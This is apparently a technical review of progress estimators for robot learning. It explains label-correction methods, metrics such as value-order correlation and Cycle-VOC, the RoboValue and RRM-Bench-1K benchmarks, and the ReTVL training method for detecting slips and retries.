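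Ye and colleagues conclude that time labels are valid only if progress never reverses and no two moments look the same. Repetitive tasks break this rule. The researchers also argue that their estimator doesn't count steps, because it received the step number as an input and could have used it to fit the mirrored labels perfectly, but didn't. This is reasonable evidence against step counting, but a model that had properly learned the average label for each image would have returned a steady 0.5. The estimator's erratic output suggests that training failed, which makes it harder to tell what the same model relies on in ordinary demonstrations.

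### UR-VC: averaging the labels before training

*UR-VC*, a method by Zhao and colleagues, uses this averaging to correct the time labels in a dataset before anyone trains a model on them. They write the label of a recurring state in episode e as g⁽ᵉ⁾ = p + ε_e, where p is the state's true progress and ε_e is that episode's timing error. If the errors are independent across episodes and average out to zero, the mean label approaches p as the number of episodes grows.

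For each frame, the method works as follows:

- A pretrained image encoder, SigLIP-2, turns the frame into a list of numbers that represents its content.
- In every other episode, the method considers only frames whose time labels are within 0.3 of the original label, and picks the most similar one.
- It discards that match if the cosine similarity is below 0.90.
- It replaces the original label with the average label of the remaining matches, or keeps the original if there are none.

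Each episode contributes at most one match. Neighboring frames in a recording share the same timing error, so counting several of them would not help cancel it. If the wrinkled shirt labeled 0.50 has matches labeled 0.28, 0.30, 0.31 and 0.35 in four other episodes, its new label is 0.31.

The time band prevents the method from matching frames that look alike but come from very different stages. It also limits the correction to 0.3, so the method can't fully correct larger setbacks. If a slip at 0.60 returns the shirt to a state that normally occurs at 0.10, the method can only use frames labeled between 0.30 and 0.90. The new label can't be below 0.30, and if no frame in that range is similar enough, the label stays at 0.60.

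Zhao and colleagues evaluated the labels on 150 episodes of a two-armed robot flattening and folding clothes. For 98% of frames, another episode contained a match with a similarity of at least 0.90. At a stricter threshold of 0.955, this fell to 69.9%. In the examples they looked at, matched frames showed the same stage of folding across garments of different colors, but they didn't measure how often matches were wrong.

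They then measured how the corrected label changed over 5% of an episode, or about 1.7 seconds. Raw time labels would rise by 0.05 over each stretch of that length. The corrected labels fell by more than 0.02 for 13.4% of frames. In the episode they show in detail, the fall coincides with a slipped grasp that puts wrinkles back into the cloth. But nobody labeled the setbacks in all 150 episodes, so the share of falls that reflect real setbacks is unknown. Some are probably noise, since the corrected curves became about a third smoother as the number of episodes available for matching grew from 50 to around 10,000.

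The corrected labels still had a correlation of 0.98 with elapsed time, so the overall upward trend survived. But this is weak evidence that the labels are accurate, because a method that can move labels by at most 0.3 will nearly always keep them close to elapsed time. Averaging also can't remove errors that all episodes share. If every operator spends most of the episode flattening the shirt, the average label for a flattened shirt will be high, even if someone would reasonably call the task half done.

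For the robot test, Zhao and colleagues trained two policies on the same 5,700 ordinary demonstrations and 1,795 demonstrations of recovery from bad cloth states. For the UR-VC policy, they also used the corrected labels to tag the top 20% of moments as positive. Each policy made 180 attempts, 30 on each of six table surfaces. The policy without tags succeeded 131 times (72.8%), and the UR-VC policy succeeded 142 times (78.9%).

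This gap could easily be due to chance. If the policies were equally good, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about 18% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement is about −3 to +15 percentage points. This calculation treats the attempts as independent, although they reused the same six garments, and it leaves out variation between training runs because there was only one policy of each kind. Eight of the 11 additional successes came from a single light-yellow tablecloth. On the other five surfaces combined, the totals were 112 and 115 out of 150. Zhao and colleagues describe the result as a positive trend, which seems fair.

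The baseline used no advantage labels, so the comparison tests the whole tagging procedure against ordinary imitation. Even a clear improvement would not have shown that correcting the labels helped. Isolating the effect of the correction would require a third policy that used tags based on raw time labels, with everything else the same.

Wang and colleagues do test plain time labels against PRIME, another method that combines information from different episodes. PRIME connects consecutive states within each demonstration, and also connects states from different demonstrations if the robot's position and the camera images are similar. The length of each connection depends on how far the arm and gripper move. The remaining distance to success is the length of the shortest path through these connections to a successful final state. Elapsed time doesn't directly affect this distance, which stays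 the same when the robot pauses and increases when the robot drifts away from the hole.

One experiment used different progress estimators to choose which demonstrated actions a policy should train on most often. It covered four real tasks, each with a clean and a noisy set of demonstrations, and tested each policy 30 times. The estimator trained on plain time labels produced a worse policy than ordinary imitation in all eight cases. On the noisy data for the standard peg-insertion task, the success rate was 16.7% with time labels, 33.3% with imitation and 73.3% with PRIME. Thirty attempts are too few to say much about any one case, but eight results in the same direction are unlikely to be chance. If the estimator had predicted exactly constant changes in progress, the training mix would have changed very little, so the harm probably came from errors in those predictions.

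In simulation, where the robot practiced by itself, the time-based reward produced an average success rate of 60.8%, compared with 54.0% for a reward given only for success and 67.4% for PRIME. This ordering is tentative because each method had only three training runs, with a spread of up to six points. Still, the two sets of results are compatible. A rough signal that later states are usually better can help a robot that would otherwise get no feedback until the end. Choosing between actions within successful demonstrations requires knowing which ones helped, and the differences between time labels don't contain that information.

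## What do the usual accuracy tests show, and what do they miss?

The standard accuracy test for a progress estimator is value-order correlation (VOC), which measures how closely the estimator's scores follow the order of the frames in a successful episode. VOC is 1 if the score rises with every frame and −1 if it falls with every frame. Ma, Hejna and colleagues introduced it in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (2024), together with Generative Value Learning, the shuffled-frame method described earlier. They wanted to compare estimators on hundreds of tasks without training a robot on each one. Before that, researchers mostly checked whether score curves for a few videos rose smoothly.

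### Computing value-order correlation

Suppose an estimator gives five frames of the cup recording the scores 0.10, 0.30, 0.20, 0.60 and 0.90. Ranked from lowest to highest, the scores are in positions 1, 3, 2, 4 and 5, while the frames are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. The second and third frames are each one rank out of place. With n frames and rank differences d, Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 6(1 + 1)/(5 × 24) = 0.90.

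Some papers instead use Pearson correlation, which is computed from the scores rather than their ranks. It is 0.92 for this example, but the two correlations can differ much more. The scores 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.90 are in increasing order, so their rank correlation with time is 1, but their Pearson correlation is only 0.73. Pearson correlation is highest when the score rises at a constant rate, so it favors estimators that reproduce t/T.

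VOC figures from different papers are not always comparable, because papers compute the correlation differently. Ma and colleagues use ranks, as does *TOPReward* (2026), which scores a video by the probability a vision-language model assigns to the task being complete. Liang and colleagues follow Robometer in using Pearson correlation in the benchmark that accompanies their survey.

### What a high correlation establishes

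In the original method, a high VOC is evidence that the model uses the images. Ma and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro 30 frames in random order, with the first frame as a reference point, so the model had to work out the order from what the frames showed. The average VOC was 0.74 on RT-1, a large set of robot demonstrations, and −0.01 on DROID, where many cameras had a poor view of the robot.

They also used VOC to detect failures in six simulated tasks. Classifying a run as successful if its VOC was at least 0.5 was right 71% of the time. But when they gave the model the frames in their original order, its scores rose steadily for almost any video, and VOC no longer separated successes from failures. Many trained estimators, including ReWiND and Robometer, receive frames in order, so for them a high VOC is much weaker evidence.

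The extreme case is a clock that gives frame t the score t/T without using the images. Its VOC is exactly 1 on any successful episode. Liang and colleagues included this clock as a control, and it scored higher than all 26 estimators for which they report a VOC. The best of those estimators, Claude Opus 5.5, reached 0.929.

VOC can also punish a correct answer, as Wang and colleagues point out in their work on error and recovery. Take the version of the cup recording in which the cup slips just after frame 60. An estimator that registers the slip might give every tenth frame these scores:

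0.10, 0.25, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60, 0.70, 0.20, 0.45, 0.80, 1.00.

The rank correlation with time is 0.71, compared with 1.00 for the clock. Shorter setbacks barely lower the correlation. For example, the corrected labels of Zhao and colleagues often fell, but their correlation with time was 0.98. A difference of 0.02 from the clock is too small to show whether an estimator detects slips.

*Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) computes VOC only on clean successes and tests setbacks separately, measuring whether scores drop and rebound around retries. *ProcVLM* (2026) also restricts VOC to successes. For failed runs, it treats the first frame with the highest score as the predicted point of failure and measures its distance from the point a human marked.

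Wang and colleagues keep the rank correlation but replace time with target values that decrease during marked errors. This is fairer, but frames without errors still largely determine the result. In their bottle-scanning data, only about 3% of the frames labeled with a task stage occur during an error. On that task, the SARM estimator had a higher rank correlation than their model (0.978 against 0.959) but a slightly larger average error.

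No version of VOC tests whether a model follows the instruction. If a video shows a cup being put on a shelf and the instruction is "wipe the table", VOC is still 1 as long as the model's scores rise steadily. *TOPReward* warns about this. Ma and colleagues also note that VOC is a poor fit for tasks like wiping or stirring, where the frames have no unique order.

### Playing the episode backward

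Reversing the video is a simple way to reveal an estimator that only tracks elapsed time. *RoboBrain 2.5* (2026), which presents a vision-language model for robots, reports separate forward and reverse tests. On one set of videos, GPT-5.2 scored 91.45 out of 100 forward and 15.29 in reverse.

*RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) combines the two directions in Cycle-VOC, which plays a successful episode forward and then backward without a break. With five frames, the sequence is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, and the score should rise until frame 5 and then fall. The score of an estimator that only tracks elapsed time rises from 1/9 to 9/9, so its correlation with the expected order is +1 in the first half and −1 in the second, for an average of 0.

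A constant score also gets 0, so a result near zero doesn't by itself identify a clock, but the separate scores for the two halves do. An estimator that sees one frame at a time gives each frame the same score in both directions, so its Cycle-VOC equals its forward VOC. LIV, an older model that compares a single image with the instruction, scored 8.33 on both.

The 32-billion-parameter version of TOPReward scored 93.59 on VOC but only 25.32 on Cycle-VOC. Robometer scored 86.05 and 89.43 on the same two metrics, and the smaller RynnValue model scored 73.19 and 81.74. Robometer and RynnValue both train on time-based targets, so such training doesn't inevitably produce a model that only tracks elapsed time. But Robometer also trains on rewound videos and RynnValue on reordered frames, so the Cycle-VOC test resembles part of their training.

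A rewound video is also an unusual kind of setback because it shows only scenes that the demonstrations contain. In reverse, a cup on a shelf returns to the gripper and retraces its path to the table, whereas a cup that is really dropped can end up in a state that no demonstration shows.

### How RoboValue tests failure and recovery

RoboValue, published in October 2026, covers 15 simulated and 20 real tasks for two-armed robots. Its 2,792 test trajectories include clean demonstrations, uncorrected errors, and successful and unsuccessful attempts at recovery. People produced all of them by remote control, so the failures are staged and may differ from the ones a learned policy makes.

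The test of terminal success compares episodes by their scores at the end. Liu and colleagues average the scores over the last 2% of each episode, pair every successful episode with every unsuccessful one from the same task, and report the percentage of pairs in which the successful episode has the higher average. Random scores get about 50%, but a constant score gets 0% because a tie doesn't count as a higher score.

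The failure-onset test uses episodes with a single error:

- Sample the score five times per second.
- Ignore reversals smaller than a fifth of the largest drop in the episode.
- Find the largest remaining decline and take its starting point as the predicted onset.
- Divide the distance from the true onset by the length of the episode.

If the cup slips at frame 60 of 100 and the score's largest decline starts at frame 45, the error is 0.15. If the score never declines, the error is the largest possible for that episode, which is 0.60 in this example. Random scores give an average error of about 0.32.

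The recovery test compares three continuations of the same initial failure. Within each stage, it adds up the changes from every earlier score to every later one, giving more weight to longer intervals. The sign of the total shows whether the score rose or fell overall. The required pattern is as follows.

| Continuation | During the failure | Afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Error left alone | Fall | No overall rise |
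| Successful recovery | Fall | Rise during the attempt, then rise once the success is visible |
| Failed recovery | Fall | Rise during the attempt, then fall once the failure is visible |

An estimator gets credit for a continuation only if it gets the direction right at every stage. Guessing by coin toss would pass the three continuations with probabilities of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, or 16.7% on average.

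This test is demanding, and it is debatable whether the score should have to rise during a recovery attempt that later fails. An estimator that gives no credit until the cup is back in the gripper would fail the test, although that is a reasonable way to measure task progress.

### How RoboValue combines its scores

The headline scores are averages, not percentages of correct answers. Liu and colleagues first average each measure over tasks, giving simulation and real robots equal weight. They then average most measures, including failure onset, over three settings: the standard one, a different robot, and different surroundings. The recovery test uses only the standard setting.

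Each result is then rescaled so that random scoring gives about 0 and perfect scoring gives 100. A measure x with a random level b becomes 100(x − b)/(100 − b). Onset error, where lower is better and the random level is 32%, becomes 100(32 − x)/32. Results worse than random are negative.

The temporal score is a weighted sum:

0.10 × VOC + 0.40 × Memory-VOC + 0.50 × reverse correlation.

Memory-VOC is VOC on long tasks in which similar scenes recur. The reverse correlation comes from the backward half of Cycle-VOC. The clock gets 100, 100 and −100 on the three parts, for a combined score of 0. The failure-and-recovery score is the unweighted average of the rescaled onset and recovery results.

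GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose model, is an example. Its average onset error of 29.9% rescales to 6.5, and its 32.5% pass rate on the recovery continuations rescales to 19.0. Its combined score is the average of the two, 12.77, which is about an eighth of the way from random to perfect.

### High temporal scores beside weak recovery scores

Liu and colleagues tested 17 model versions without task-specific examples and seven with one demonstration per task. These are some of the results from the tests without examples.

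| Model | Main source of its scores | Temporal score | Failure and recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | General model, prompted | 89.97 | 12.77 |
| Flora | Graded outcomes and task steps | 81.44 | 15.60 |
| Robometer-4B | Time labels and comparisons of runs | 52.90 | 5.27 |
| RynnValue-4B | Seconds remaining | 43.36 | −13.33 |
| TOPReward-32B | General model, prompted | 34.46 | −10.83 |
| VLAC-8B | Share of remaining time | 18.03 | −26.99 |

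Flora scored 15.60 on failure and recovery, the best result without examples. A version of Robo-Dopamine, which compares pairs of states, reached 17.30 with one demonstration per task. The clock would get about −75 by the same formulas, mainly because its progress estimate never declines, which gives it the maximum onset error.

In failed recoveries, GPT-6.1 Sol's score correctly fell during the initial failure 65.5% of the time, rose during the recovery attempt 60.5% of the time, and fell after the attempt had visibly failed 48.4% of the time. It got all three right in 31.5% of cases. The model had an advantage in this comparison because its prompt included instructions to keep credit for completed work and lower the estimate if that work was undone.

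Robometer's temporal score is lower than one would expect from its VOC and Cycle-VOC because its Memory-VOC was only 2.36. RynnValue-4B scored −23.89 on Memory-VOC. A model that only counted frames would score 100, so clearly neither was just counting frames. They seem to have lost track of completed steps when the scene looked the same as it had earlier, even though their input included earlier frames.

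Of the models in the benchmark, only Robometer, RynnValue and VLAC take their main training targets from elapsed or remaining time. None of the three trains purely on normalized time labels (t/T) from successful demonstrations, so the results can't isolate the harm those labels do. The results do show that replacing the labels isn't enough, since models trained without such labels also did poorly on failure and recovery.

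### Ranking whole runs and following changes within them

RRM-Bench-1K, the benchmark Liang and colleagues published in November 2026, uses failures that learned policies produced themselves. Its 1,117 videos cover 52 tasks on five kinds of robot. Annotators marked when each part of a task was completed or lost, and fixed rules turned these marks into a task-state score that can fall. Four groups of videos separate success from things that usually accompany it:

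- **Action and effect:** the robot makes the right motion without the required result, such as pressing a switch that doesn't flip.
- **Constraints:** it handles something competently but uses the wrong object, destination or order.
- **Persistence:** it achieves a condition and later loses it.
- **Visibility:** the camera doesn't show whether the task succeeded.

Liang and colleagues tested 27 evaluators, and the best were good at ranking whole runs. In 28 tasks whose runs differed in final completion, GPT-6.1 Sol gave its highest final score to the most complete run 85% of the time, compared with 44% for a random choice. Flora did so 75% of the time and TOPReward 38%, which is worse than chance.

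Final scores were also useful for filtering. When Liang and colleagues kept the top 10% of runs by Robometer's final score, every one was fully complete. A random selection would have been 47% complete. This is encouraging for using such scores to collect good training data, but it doesn't extend to all time-based models. VLAC-8B's selection was only 40% complete.

Tracking changes within a run was much harder. Liang and colleagues compared frames one second apart and kept the 17,381 steps in which the task state rose or fell, including 1,702 falls. An evaluator had to predict the direction of each change, and an unchanged score counted as an error.

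F1 summarizes performance on falls by combining precision (P, the share of predicted falls that are real) and recall (R, the share of real falls that the evaluator detects) as 2PR/(P + R). Robometer's precision was 0.181 and its recall 0.263, for an F1 of 0.214. It missed about three-quarters of the real falls, and more than four in five of the falls it predicted were not real.

| Evaluator | VOC | Fully complete runs in the top 10% | F1 on falls |
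|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 1.000 | Cannot rank runs | 0 |
| Robometer-4B | 0.832 | 100% | 0.214 |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.807 | 93% | 0.072 |
| RynnValue-8B | 0.522 | 90% | 0.236 |
| Flora | 0.915 | 90% | 0.252 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, given the sequence | 0.898 | 87% | 0.366 |
| VLAC-8B | 0.414 | 40% | 0.169 |

RoboReward, which grades runs from 1 to 5, shows this gap most clearly. It filtered complete runs very well but caught only 4.4% of falls in progress, partly because five grades are too coarse to show most changes. Across the 18 specialized evaluators that Liang and colleagues compared on single-camera video, the rank correlation between VOC and F1 for detecting falls was only 0.38.

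Overall accuracy hides the weakness because 90.2% of the scored steps are rises. A program that always answered "rising" would therefore be more accurate than every evaluator. The highest accuracy was 86.5%, for GPT-6.1 Sol when it received two frames at a time.

The low F1 values are partly due to how the labels work. Just over half of the falls come at the end of a failed attempt. The labels include temporary credit during an attempt and drop it if the attempt fails, so an estimator that gives no temporary credit has none to remove and misses the fall. Only 66 falls, from seven runs, occur when the robot loses a condition it had already achieved, which is too few to compare models precisely on that kind of loss.

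In the visibility videos, a poorer view lowered performance for 24 of 26 single-camera evaluators, and none had a way to signal that the view was inadequate. In the few videos that showed nothing relevant to the task, most general-purpose models still reported progress when given two frames at a time.

Only five of the 14 specialized methods in this benchmark learn mainly from time-based targets: Robometer, RynnValue, VLAC, Large Reward Models and Robo-ValueRL. Many of the weak results on falls therefore come from models trained with other kinds of supervision, as was also true in RoboValue.

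### The smallest useful test set

A team with one robot and one task can test an estimator with six kinds of episode. For the cup task, these would be:

- **Clean successes**, some fast and some slow. The score should rise and end high. VOC belongs here, with the clock's result beside it.
- **Stalls**, in which the arm waits for several seconds or repeatedly closes on air before finishing. The score should stay about level during the stall. These recordings are especially important because RoboValue has no separate category for stalls, and the rise-or-fall test in RRM-Bench-1K leaves out steps with no change.
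- **Losses without recovery**, in which the cup falls and stays down. The score should drop soon after the fall and remain below its earlier peak.
- **Losses with recovery**, in which the robot picks the cup up again and shelves it. The score should drop, rise again, and finish about as high as in a clean success.
- **Near misses**, such as a cup left beside the shelf or still held by the gripper at the shelf's edge. Their final scores should be lower than those of completed runs.
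- **Wrong-object runs**, in which the robot shelves a bowl instead. The score should stay low for "put the cup on the shelf". Swapping the instruction on an existing video is a cheaper first check. When Liu and colleagues changed only the object in the instruction, Robometer gave the correct version the larger gain just 54.3% of the time.

If the robot will use the estimator live, the test should give the estimator only the frames available up to each moment. A clock that estimates progress live from elapsed time alone can divide that time by the average length of the demonstrations. Successful and failed episodes should also have similar lengths, so that duration doesn't reveal the outcome.

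Each kind of episode needs its own result, because many clean successes can hide poor performance on everything else. Twenty episodes of each kind, 120 in total, should expose gross errors but can't establish high reliability. If the estimator handles 18 of 20 drops correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on drops still runs from about 70% to 97%.

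## What does the estimator report when a robot stalls, slips or tries again?

Suppose a robot arm has to put a blue block on a green one and then a red block on the blue one. If each of the four steps counts for a quarter of the task, true progress is 0.25 when the gripper holds the blue block, 0.50 when that block is on the green one, 0.75 when the gripper holds the red block, and 1.00 when the tower is complete. In a clean 20-second demonstration, the robot finishes a step every five seconds, so the time labels at those moments match true progress.

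Three kinds of estimator could learn from such demonstrations:

- A **single-frame** estimator receives only the current image. *TimeRewarder* includes this design as a simple comparison for its own frame pairs.
- A **window** estimator receives the last two seconds of video.
- A **clock-like** estimator receives the whole history and has learned to follow elapsed time. Its score rises by 0.05 per second until it reaches 1.00.

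The table gives their likely scores in four runs that depart from the clean demonstration. The numbers are illustrative, not measured.

| Run | True progress | Single frame | Window | Clock-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pause:** the arm stops from 10 to 16 s, grasps the red block at 21 s and finishes at 26 s | 0.50 until 21 s, then 0.75 and 1.00 | Level near 0.50 during the pause | Usually level near 0.50 | Rises from 0.50 to 0.80 during the pause, 1.00 at 20 s |
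| **Drop, no recovery:** the red block falls at 18 s and rolls off the table | Falls from 0.75 to 0.50 and stays there | Stays near 0.90 or rises | May dip briefly, then rises | 1.00 at 20 s |
| **Drop and retry:** the red block lands near its starting point, and the robot grasps it again at 23 s and finishes at 28 s | Falls from 0.75 to 0.50, then 0.75 and 1.00 | Falls from 0.90 to about 0.50, then recovers | Dips less, then rises | 1.00 from 20 s on |
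| **Repeated misses:** the gripper keeps closing beside the red block until 30 s | Stays at 0.50 | Swings between about 0.50 and 0.75 | Swings or climbs | 1.00 from 20 s on |

### The pause

The image doesn't change during the pause, so the single-frame score should stay the same. The window score should also stay level if the demonstrations include pauses before the end. If operators held the arm still only at the end of a recording, a motionless window is evidence of a late frame, and the score may jump toward 1.00.

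The clock-like estimator's output rises by 0.30 while the robot does nothing, and it reaches 1.00 a second before the gripper holds the red block. Whether training produces such an estimator depends partly on the demonstrations. De Boer and colleagues found that every trained model beat a frame-counting baseline on a dataset whose videos ranged from 19 to 145 frames and whose images clearly showed progress. When demonstrations have similar lengths, counting frames works much better, so training puts less pressure on a model to use the images.

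### The drop without recovery

After the red block rolls away, the arm still descends over the tower, opens its empty gripper and withdraws. No successful demonstration contains a two-block tower with the red block missing, so the training labels don't determine the score for this scene. The closest training images show the arm in the same position with the red block in its gripper, and their labels are around 0.90. A single-frame estimator will probably keep its score high, unless it depends strongly on the red block. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues add rewound videos to ReWiND's training data because a model that overfits to successes may give high rewards to unseen failures.

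The fall stays in the window for only two seconds, and no demonstration trained the model to lower the score when a block falls. After that, the window shows an arm descending, releasing and withdrawing, which in every demonstration happened when the task was almost done.

Existing models score failures like this very differently. In one run from the benchmark by Liang and colleagues, a robot putting books back knocks the whole shelf over after 19.6 seconds, which reduces the task state to zero. Scores from five of the nine evaluators plotted for that run dropped to 0.05 or below. Flora's score stayed near 0.5, and the scores from PRIMO-R1 and VLAC-Cut ended higher than before the accident. About 41% of the benchmark's decreases in task state followed a dropped object or a failed release, and general-purpose models that received the video as a sequence detected only 12–39% of these decreases.

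Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues show examples in which Robometer's score climbs, then drops sharply when an object falls or spills. They chose these examples to illustrate failure detection, and Robometer's training goes beyond time labels on successful demonstrations. The examples therefore show that an estimator trained partly on time labels can react to such failures, but not how often one trained only on time labels would.

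### The drop and the successful retry

Here the red block lands close to where it started. In clean demonstrations, nearly the same scene appears just after the robot places the blue block, with a label of 0.50. Because of the averaging described earlier, the single-frame score falls from 0.90 to about 0.50.

Operators drop blocks too, so suppose half of the demonstrations are clean and the other half contain exactly this slip and retry, which makes them last 28 seconds. The gripper carrying the red block close to the tower is now labeled 18/20 = 0.90 in a clean demonstration, and 18/28 = 0.64 and 26/28 = 0.93 for the two carries in a retry demonstration. These labels average 0.82. The scene after the drop has the labels 0.50, 0.36 and 0.64, which still average 0.50. With the retries included, the single-frame score falls by 0.32 instead of 0.40.

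The window estimator does worse in this example, even though it receives more information. Only retry demonstrations contain a window with the slip, so the clean demonstrations can't pull the score down. In those retry demonstrations, the labels rise from 0.64 to 0.71 over the two seconds after the slip. The score therefore falls only from 0.82 to 0.64, and then increases while the red block is still lying on the table. Zhao and colleagues describe the general risk that an estimator trained on biased time labels may smooth over the setbacks in its own training data.

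Estimators with other training targets can score stalls, slips and retries correctly. Robo-Dopamine, for example, learns from keyframes that people have marked. In selected examples from *PRM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Robo-Dopamine's score drops sharply when a robot loses a block, stays flat or low during unproductive movement, and rises again when the robot recovers.

### Repeated failed grasps

A missed grasp loses no progress if the robot wasn't holding anything, a distinction that Nie and colleagues also make when annotating setbacks. True progress therefore stays at 0.50 however many times the robot misses. *ProcVLM* expects long stretches of repeated grasp attempts when a policy runs on its own.

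A failed attempt to pick up the red block looks like progress because the robot reaches, closes its fingers and lifts, just as it does when the demonstrations go from 0.50 to 0.75. In a single image, fingers closed around the block can be hard to tell from fingers closed just in front of it, so the score rises with each attempt and falls when the arm backs away. The window estimator's input contains the same movements. If it scores changes between frames and adds them up, the total could even climb from one attempt to the next, because moving back down toward the block looks like another approach and may not cancel the earlier gain.

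A flower-arranging run in the benchmark by Liang and colleagues shows several of these patterns. Three attempts failed before two flowers stayed in the vase, which left the task half done. Scores from two Robo-Dopamine models fell at each failure and ended near 0.5. Scores from PRIMO-R1 and VLAC-Cut rose through every failure. Claude Opus 5.5's score rose during each carry and fell when the carry ended, whether or not the flower stayed in place, so it finished near zero. It seems to have followed the carrying movement more than the result.

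Even a correct flat score needs interpretation. *Causal-History Test-Time Scaling for Failure Recovery in Autoregressive World-Action Models* (2026) notes that a brief plateau may come from noise in the reward model or from reasonable contact-heavy movements, so its recovery system waits until the lack of progress persists. The system also counts the steps since accumulated progress last rose clearly above its previous peak, which detects a robot that repeatedly gains and loses the same 0.25 of progress.

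None of the estimators in these examples tracks elapsed time alone, but many track it more closely than task state. Liang and colleagues looked at 131 runs that contained setbacks or ended unfinished. For 17 of the 27 evaluators, the scores correlated better with elapsed time than with task state in most of these runs. Robometer's scores did so in 75% of the runs and GPT-6.1 Sol's in 39%. The difference between the two correlations is usually small, with a median of at most 0.05. One possible cause is the spacing and order cues that Huang and colleagues tried to remove.

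### Training on the moment a correction begins

*Beyond Monotonic Progress*, published in June 2026, studies retries inside demonstrations and introduces a training method for them called ReTVL. For each retry, annotators mark only the start of the correction, because the start of the mistake and the end of the recovery are harder to agree on. Three annotators differed by an average of 0.19 seconds on the start of the correction, 0.51 seconds on the start of the mistake and 0.66 seconds on the end of the recovery. Marking took about 43 seconds per trajectory.

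ReTVL assumes that the score should be lowest around the marked moment. At five frames per second, it takes frames from three periods:

- 2.4 to 0.4 seconds before the correction starts,
- within 0.2 seconds of the start,
- 0.4 to 2.4 seconds after it.

Training then uses pairs of frames, each with its recent history. A frame from before or after should score higher than one at the start of the correction. When both frames come from the same side, the one further from the start should score higher. If V⁺ is the score that should be higher and V⁻ the other, the loss is a weighted and rescaled form of the ranking loss described earlier:

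−w log σ((V⁺ − V⁻)/0.1), with w = exp(−d/6),

where d is the number of frames between the higher-scoring frame and the marked moment. The weight w reduces the influence of distant frames, which are less certain to belong to the mistake or the recovery. For a frame six steps away, w is 0.37. If the scores are 0.60 and 0.50 in the right order, the loss is about 0.12. If they are the wrong way round, it is about 0.48.

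Outside these periods, successful demonstrations keep their ordinary t/T labels, and the last frames of failed runs get 0. Suppose the robot in the 28-second demonstration starts its correction at 19 seconds. The time labels stop at about 16.6 seconds, with a value of 0.59, and resume at 21.4 seconds, with a value of 0.76, although the red block is still on the table. The pairs teach the model that progress should dip, but the labels around the dip still include the time lost to the mistake.

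The annotation rules also exclude objects that fall out of reach and corrections that don't improve the situation. These account for much of what goes wrong in the four runs, so ReTVL learns directly from the drop with a successful retry, but not from the unrecovered drop or an endless series of missed grasps.

### What the ReTVL experiments measured

The experiments cover four tasks on a real robot arm: picking up a spoon, stacking three blocks in the order used above, folding a towel, and putting a cylinder in a drawer. Each task had 30 annotated trajectories for training and 20 others for testing. Of the 120 training trajectories, 80 included retries, 22 were clean successes and 18 were failures. The training set also had 104 marked corrections.

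The main local test compares the score at the start of a correction separately with the average score over the second before it and the second after it. The step-to-success model in the table follows the value function of Amin and colleagues, described earlier, which learns how many steps remain. The clock's results follow from the definitions.

| Estimator | VOC on clean successes | Score higher before the correction | Score higher after the correction starts |
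|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 1.000 | 0% | 100% |
| Robometer | 0.994 | 8.6% | 82.8% |
| TOPReward | 0.903 | 32.9% | 91.7% |
| Step-to-success | 0.985 | 29.6% | 85.4% |
| ReTVL | 0.987 | 74.0% | 96.7% |

Robometer's results resemble the clock's. Its score usually kept rising through the mistake and into the correction, even though its VOC was the highest of the four trained or prompted models. The step-to-success model and ReTVL differ by only 0.002 in VOC but by 44 percentage points in their results before the correction.

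This gap may overstate ReTVL's advantage, because ReTVL is trained to produce almost exactly the ordering that the test measures. ReTVL also trains on 30 trajectories of each task, with the corrections marked, after starting from Robometer, whereas the paper appears to use Robometer and TOPReward as released. The step-to-success model is a fairer comparison because it started from the same model and also trained on the tasks, but its targets didn't use the marked corrections.

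The test can penalize a perfect estimator. In the block-stacking run, the red block falls at 18 seconds. If the correction starts at 19 seconds, an estimator that dropped to 0.50 as soon as the block fell would have the same score at the marked moment as in the second before it, which counts as a miss. So the 8.6% doesn't mean that Robometer failed to react to 91.4% of mistakes. A looser measure in the same paper counts any drop near the correction that is large for that trajectory. Robometer's score dropped this way in 43.5% of cases, the step-to-success model's in 72.1% and ReTVL's in 87.4%. This measure may be too generous, since a drop of just over 0.01 can be enough.

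Sampling error is a smaller concern for this comparison. If retries were as common in the 80 test trajectories as in the training set, there were about 70, and the 95% confidence interval around ReTVL's 74.0% would run from about 63% to 83%. The other models' scores fall well outside it. It's less clear whether the result would hold for other robots, tasks or kinds of mistake. The retries here mostly follow small errors such as a misaligned grasp, which may be why Robometer looks worse than in its own examples of dropped and spilled objects. In the benchmark by Liang and colleagues, Robometer detected 55% of the falls in which the robot lost something it had already achieved, roughly twice its rate for all falls, although those cases came from only seven runs.

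One variant of ReTVL helps separate the effect of the marks from the effect of the pairs. It used the marks to insert a dip into the progress labels by hand, then trained the model to reproduce those labels. Its VOC was 0.994, but it scored the period before the correction higher in only 48.6% of cases. Part of the improvement therefore seems to come from marking the retries, and much of the rest from comparing frames directly.

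### From better scores to better imitation

The paper also used the scores to weight demonstrations for imitation training. Each short sequence of actions got more weight the more the score rose while the robot carried it out. The policies trained on a separate mix of good and bad demonstrations, with 80 for the spoon task and 200 for each of the others. Each policy made 20 attempts per task.

| Training method | Spoon | Blocks | Towel | Drawer | Average success |
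|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 60% | 45% | 50% | 10% | 41% |
| Step-to-success weights | 65% | 80% | 65% | 40% | 63% |
| ReTVL weights | 85% | 95% | 80% | 60% | 80% |

Policy success is stronger evidence than the ordering test, because a policy can't succeed just by matching ReTVL's assumptions about the shape of the score. With ReTVL's weights, policies succeeded 14 more times in 80 attempts than with the step-to-success weights, a difference of 17.5 percentage points with a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 31 points. That interval treats the attempts as independent and leaves out variation between training runs. Even the step-to-success weights beat plain imitation on every task, so an estimator that misses many local mistakes can still help weight data.

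ReTVL may have done better because it gave zero weight to more of the harmful actions. Annotators separately marked these actions in the test trajectories. ReTVL's scores gave positive weight to 20.6% of the marked sequences, compared with 74.3% for the step-to-success model and 89.6% for Robometer. But ReTVL also wrongly gave zero weight to 14.6% of the sequences from successful runs, compared with 8.5% for Robometer. The paper didn't train a policy with Robometer's weights, so it doesn't show how much Robometer's 8.6% on the ordering test would have hurt a robot's performance.

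## Can better labels make the estimate fall when the task goes backwards?

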